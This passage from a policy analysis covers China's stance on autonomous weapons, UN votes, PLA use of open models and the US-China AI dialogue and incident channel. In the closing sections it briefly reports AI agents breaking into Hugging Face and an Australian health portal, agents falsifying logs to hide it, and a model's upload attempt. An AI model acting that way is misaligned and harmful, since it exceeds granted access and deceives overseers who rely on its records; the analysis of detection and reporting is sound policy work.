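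China can answer that a broad treaty would not bind the major military powers. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines has more than 160 parties, but China, Russia and the United States are not among them. The 2022 paper cites the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as the model. It prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser range-finders, which can also damage eyes. The major powers accepted the protocol, and it affected a real product, a blinding laser that a Chinese state company was offering for export in 1995.

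This is a good argument for narrow bans in general, but a weaker one for the ban China proposes. The blinding-laser protocol stopped a weapon that someone was already trying to sell, whereas nobody is known to be selling a weapon with all five features.

China's second category, acceptable weapons, is more useful. A binding rule that people must always be able to suspend an autonomous weapon would prohibit the swarm in the example and might require changes to some weapons already in service. It would also be easier to apply than a rule about "meaningful" control, since engineers can test whether a stop command works, including under jamming. But China has proposed that each state regulate these weapons as it sees fit. Its ban would matter much more if the treaty also included the rules for acceptable weapons.

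### The Geneva talks up to 2026

In December 2021 China submitted a broader paper on military AI to the CCW, which Xinhua (2021) described as China's first proposal to regulate military AI. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said that great powers in particular should restrain themselves in developing AI weapons. The South China Morning Post reported that he also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". The phrase was most likely aimed at the United States.

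In October 2025, China's delegation to the General Assembly supported negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature" and said countries should first agree on how to define the weapons and what the rules should cover, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). Settling definitions first is reasonable, but China's own definition is one reason countries have not agreed, and the consensus rule lets China help decide when conditions are mature. Mako thinks China's narrow criteria help keep the two sides apart.

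The group of governmental experts made more progress than many observers expected. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it adopted a report by consensus. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that the laws of war apply, and requires human judgement and control in using such weapons. It also covers responsibility for what the weapons do and ways to reduce risk. It does not settle whether a future agreement should be binding.

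China joined this consensus, so it has accepted at least the principle that there should be common rules for weapons outside its own narrow ban. The text was weaker than many governments wanted. Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few unnamed delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China's delegate briefly welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage.

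### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to start a year of negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations, while the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

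Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The conference did not finish until early on 21 November.

The parties agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not clearly ordered negotiations on a binding instrument. The disputes over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing countries' compliance with the existing convention.

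Activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The outcome suits China because it keeps the subject in the CCW, continues the work by consensus and postpones the decision on a binding treaty. China did not have to block anything in public to get it. American and Russian opposition was probably enough to produce this result, so it does not show that China caused it.

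### Votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly also votes on these weapons every year. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December. Totals change slightly between the two votes. In 2024, support for the resolution on autonomous weapons rose from 161 countries to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

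| Resolution | Body | For–against–abstained | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | First Committee | 164–5–8 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | First Committee | 161–3–13 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Full Assembly | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | First Committee | 163–5–9 | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 | First Committee | 165–2–6 | For | For |
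| Military AI, 2025 | Full Assembly | 167–5–5 | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | Full Assembly | 118–9–44 | Not against | Against |

China almost certainly voted for the 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every country that opposed the resolution or abstained, and China is not among them. For the nuclear resolution, it lists only the nine opponents. China is not one of them, so it may have supported the resolution, abstained or not voted.

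China votes for resolutions that call for more discussion of military AI and abstains on those that press for rules on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it abstained on a resolution that asked the CCW's parties to finish their work in Geneva with a view to future negotiations. Reluctance to commit to negotiations explains this vote better than a preference for holding the weapons talks in Geneva. That preference may have contributed to its 2024 abstention, since that year's resolution arranged meetings in New York that every UN member could attend, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

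China's preference for Geneva is also hard to reconcile with its diplomacy on civilian AI, where it promotes the General Assembly because every country has an equal vote there. For autonomous weapons it prefers the CCW, a treaty with 128 parties, in which a single government can block negotiations even though 163 voted for them in October 2026. China can fairly reply that all the major military powers belong to the CCW and that an agreement without them would achieve little. The United States makes much the same argument.

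China has still voted against resolutions on autonomous weapons less often than the United States or Russia. The United States voted for them in 2023 and 2024 but against them in 2025. According to The Straits Times, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining lets China tell developing countries that it favours a treaty without having to negotiate one.

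### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI in 2023. Like the civilian AI summits, they produce voluntary texts.

| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action, a general appeal for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, with more specific principles | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
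| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration on human responsibility, chains of command and oversight | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

At the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, about 60 countries endorsed the final text. China sent a representative but did not endorse it. When reporters asked about this, the Foreign Ministry did not criticise any particular passage and instead pointed to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The text's call for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because Xi accepted that principle two months later in talks with President Biden. China may have objected to principles that American allies had largely drafted, as it may also have done at the civilian AI summit in Seoul that May.

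Of the more than 80 countries participating in A Coruña, Spain, 35 supported the declaration on military AI, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which relays a Reuters report. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but China and the United States did not. Officials said governments feared that limiting their own forces would help rivals that accepted no limits. This concern applies to China as much as to the United States, though neither is known to have given it as a reason for not signing.

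### Human control of nuclear weapons

At their 2024 meeting in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

The Lima statement concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still help process the satellite and radar data a leader relies on. This matters for China because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so a Chinese leader would decide during or after a reported attack. The Pentagon says China is also preparing to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. A human could then make the final decision within minutes, based on a machine's false alarm.

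The General Assembly's 2025 resolution goes further than the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France, which had promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes this resolution and the one on military AI as pioneering efforts to understand the dangers.

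The two governments published much less common ground after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" | The two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control |

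The American account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, in a CNBC interview reported by Rediff (2026). Xinhua attributes the Chinese version to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have accurately described a private understanding, or he may have interpreted a general remark about human control as a promise about military decisions.

Even Bessent's version would allow most of the weapons discussed above. A person who launches a loitering munition is "involved" in the attack, and a navy could say that shooting down one missile is not a major military action. His version would exclude more weapons if "involved" meant that a person must approve each strike, but neither government has defined the word. American and Chinese officials were due to meet again on AI after the summit, and a written definition would be a modest but useful result.

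### AI in the Chinese armed forces

Chinese officials do not claim that China will keep AI out of its armed forces. In June 2026, disarmament ambassador Shen Jian called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend" but insisted that all weapons stay under human control, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The Defence Ministry also insisted on human control in March, when reporters asked about American pressure on AI companies to allow unrestricted military use of their technology (China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026)). No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused a request from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and doing so would be very risky.

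The PLA has worked on drone swarms for years. CNAS notes that China's air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous swarms on the same day in 2018 that Chinese diplomats proposed their ban on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The competition was compatible with the proposal, which would have banned only the use of such weapons. The competing swarms were also unlikely to be indiscriminate or impossible to stop, as weapons had to be to fall under the ban.

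In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. The drones could coordinate among themselves if they lost contact with the operator. This is a sensible design for a battlefield where the enemy jams radio signals, but a soldier who has lost contact with a drone cannot suspend it. Such a swarm probably meets China's standard for an acceptable weapon if its drones fly home after losing contact, but it does not if they go on attacking.

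The PLA's researchers have also used open-weight models, including Llama, from the American company Meta. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool designed to process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it could do little about a model they had already downloaded. Days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

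DeepSeek's models have since become more prominent. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had helped China's military and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. Reuters could not independently verify this. That October, after its own review of research papers, patents and tenders, Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks autonomously. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

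These reports are good evidence that the PLA and its suppliers want to use open models, but they provide little evidence of what works in combat. A tender lists what a unit hopes to buy, and researchers have reason to exaggerate their results. Many of the reported uses are ordinary, such as helping doctors in military hospitals. None of the reports shows a language model choosing targets for a Chinese weapon in service.

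The PLA's use of DeepSeek does not show that it has a special arrangement with the company either, because anyone can download the weights. Foreign armies can do the same, so China's open releases also supply military users abroad.

The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, which gives it a strong reason of its own to want human control of weapons. This makes China's statements more credible where they concern a commander's ability to stop a weapon. It is less reassuring about civilians, because a weapon that obeys its commander can still attack the wrong people.

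Outsiders have few ways to check what rules China applies to its autonomous weapons. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but Mako finds that it reveals very little about its reviews. He adds that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building. The Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve some of them before development and again before use. China has not published an equivalent, so a foreign government cannot tell whether China requires a swarm to have a working recall command before it enters service.

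## Talks with the United States and the dispute over slowing AI

China says all countries should govern AI together, with the UN at the centre. In 2026 it opened separate talks with the United States, whose government rejects global governance of AI. China calls these talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

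### Why Beijing wants two-country talks

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so a serious accident is likely to start in one of the two countries. It would be most dangerous if the other country mistook it for an attack.

China also wants things that the UN cannot give it, such as an easing of American chip controls, which only Washington can grant. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes Xi's warmth towards Trump as perhaps his best way to stop the chip dispute from getting worse. Summits also give China equal standing with the United States. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of the right way for the two to get along "as two major countries".

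The talks are compatible with China's case for universal rules as long as they cover only the two governments' own conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and then drafted a nuclear non-proliferation treaty that almost every state later joined. China's 2023 initiative asked the major powers in particular to be careful with military AI.

The two positions conflict when Washington and Beijing settle matters that affect other countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A warning channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. China could address this by proposing the same duty to warn at the UN or in WAICO, but it is not known to have done so.

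### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nothing was signed. The headline slightly overstates the lack of results, because China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue a few days later.

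The dialogue began in New York in September, at trade talks the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first within the trade talks, but the two governments had discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

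Moving AI into the trade talks has an advantage for both sides, because He Lifeng outranks the diplomats who went to Geneva and is better placed to commit other Chinese ministries. But either side can now hold up safety work to win concessions on tariffs or minerals.

At the end of the state visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

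In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report from a news aggregator, says they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" but does not list any. The same day, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules and would work on them together, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. He had told the APEC summit that he opposed global regulation. The two statements are consistent if he wants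 only the United States and China to write the rules.

EconoTimes points out that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not describe a safety mechanism. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had by then agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other of incidents. This is weaker than the September announcement that they had agreed to establish a channel. The newspaper may have paraphrased loosely, but nothing public suggests that the channel was working by then.

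### "Super intelligence"

The American and Chinese statements from September use different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
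| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump: guardrails and reasonable rules | The two countries should coordinate to prevent risks and keep AI under human control |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that outperforms people in almost every field. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese government's English text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both use "AI" throughout. China's Foreign Ministry used "super intelligence" in its account of the Shenzhen meeting only when reporting Trump's remarks.

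The disagreement is harmless as long as both sides mean the same thing. It would matter in a written agreement, because no "SI incident" has ever happened in the researchers' sense of the term, and an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could say that none had occurred.

### The session due in November

It is unclear whether the next session took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Most other accounts gave only the month. Wallstreetcn reported that when a reporter asked in October about the date and who would attend, China's Foreign Ministry told him to ask the responsible department.

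The leaders' meeting may have replaced the dialogue. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026) reports that Bessent had said the United States would focus on superintelligence in talks with China in Shenzhen. But five days after the two leaders met, a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due in November.

By 1 December, there was no public report of a session on 27 November. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). A similar announcement about AI talks would have been easy to make, so the session may well have been delayed, though the governments could also have met privately.

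The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's Commerce Ministry then complained on 1 December that the US Treasury had imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so the Chinese team will be discussing safety with the department that sanctioned the start-ups. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

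### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was developing so fast that it could endanger humanity. He urged American laboratories to slow down together so that safeguards could keep up, and he wanted regulators to step in.

The Trump administration rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI, saying that the United States could not risk slowing down because China was not. China also rejected the proposal, which China Daily called a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast.

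The charge about profit is partly fair. A slowdown agreed by the leading companies would protect them from competitors, and regulators would normally be suspicious of rivals who agreed to hold back their products. But a real slowdown would also reduce Anthropic's sales, and Amodei's motives don't determine whether AI is moving too fast.

China's better reason to refuse a slowdown is that it is behind. If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would remain. China might not even know how large the lead was, because American companies could stop releasing models and keep improving them privately. The chip controls, which Anthropic supports, would also still be in place.

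A slowdown need not affect both countries equally. A limit on the computing power used for training would stop the leaders first. A limit of 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would probably already affect several American companies. The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that, so Chinese developers could still increase theirs fivefold. Such a limit would narrow the gap but also stop China from pulling ahead. That may be enough for Beijing to refuse, since its 2017 national plan aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

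China also denies that its own progress is the danger, though Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says the country is planning more regulation than its dismissive reply suggests. The 2026 incidents in which American AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal give some support to China's position.

But that record partly reflects who looks for problems and publishes them. Cohere, not Alibaba, reported the Qwen model's upload attempt. Chinese models are also only months behind on cyber tasks, so by early 2027 they may be able to do what American agents did in July. They would then pose the same risks as American ones, and anyone could run them without the developer's supervision.

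Each government can cite the other's refusal to slow down as a reason not to slow down itself. A more modest idea may have better prospects. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Required tests would delay dangerous models without locking in either country's place in the race, and Bessent has already said he wants to compare testing practices.

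### What an incident channel would need

A channel for AI incidents could be as simple as a phone line. To be useful, it needs answers to four questions.

**What counts as an incident?** Neither government has said. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The American proposal in September was about threats to national security. These definitions give different results:

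| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads files on a government health portal | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Thieves copy an unreleased model | No | Not yet | Yes |
| A criminal uses a downloaded model to rob a bank | No, because a person directs it | Yes | Probably not |

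The best starting point is a narrow definition of which incidents to report. Both governments could agree to report any AI agent that gets into the other country's computers without permission, because neither wants the other to mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Model theft would be harder to include, since the victim might suspect the other government.

Triolo says that before China and the United States could tell each other about serious AI incidents, both would need rules requiring large AI companies to report them. California has such a rule for developers of the most advanced models, but the reports go to a state office. In China, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, though this rule may not cover a model that misbehaves in a laboratory without causing damage.

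Companies can also be slow to find out that their own AI agents have carried out an attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an attack by agents running on its model.

He Lifeng and Bessent lead the talks, but neither can be on call at all hours for AI incidents or read an agent's logs. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. The United States has CAISI, but China has no close equivalent, so Beijing would have to name an agency, most likely the internet regulator or the industry ministry. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says both countries' leaders should hear quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command systems.

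Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an attack was not under way. Even a government that had launched a deliberate attack would say it was an accident.

Logs would help, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying their logs, so the records would have to come from systems the agent could not change, such as the network equipment of the company running it. Shutting the agent down would be even better evidence. If Washington first told Beijing which internet addresses the agent was using, Chinese engineers could see the traffic stop for themselves.

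Each side would also worry that its reports would reveal weaknesses or trade secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first notice could therefore give only the time, the addresses, the systems affected and whether the agent has stopped, and the details could come later.

### Whether Beijing would use it

Schaefer thinks China might respond to a major incident by communicating less, as it did with COVID-19. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about the new disease. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China also declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

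A crisis can also give governments a reason to talk. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a hotline eight months later.

Whether Beijing would tell Washington about an AI incident probably depends on the incident. If a Chinese model caused harm only inside China, officials would have reason to hide it and little to gain from disclosing it. If a Chinese agent got into an American power grid, Washington could take silence as a sign of guilt and retaliate, so Beijing would have a strong reason to explain. The balloon case suggests that even then Beijing might not take Washington's call.

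The two sides can make that less likely by using the channel when nothing is wrong. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send test messages every hour. Even a weekly test between Washington and Beijing would show that somebody is at the other end, and would make it routine to send a short notice about a minor incident.
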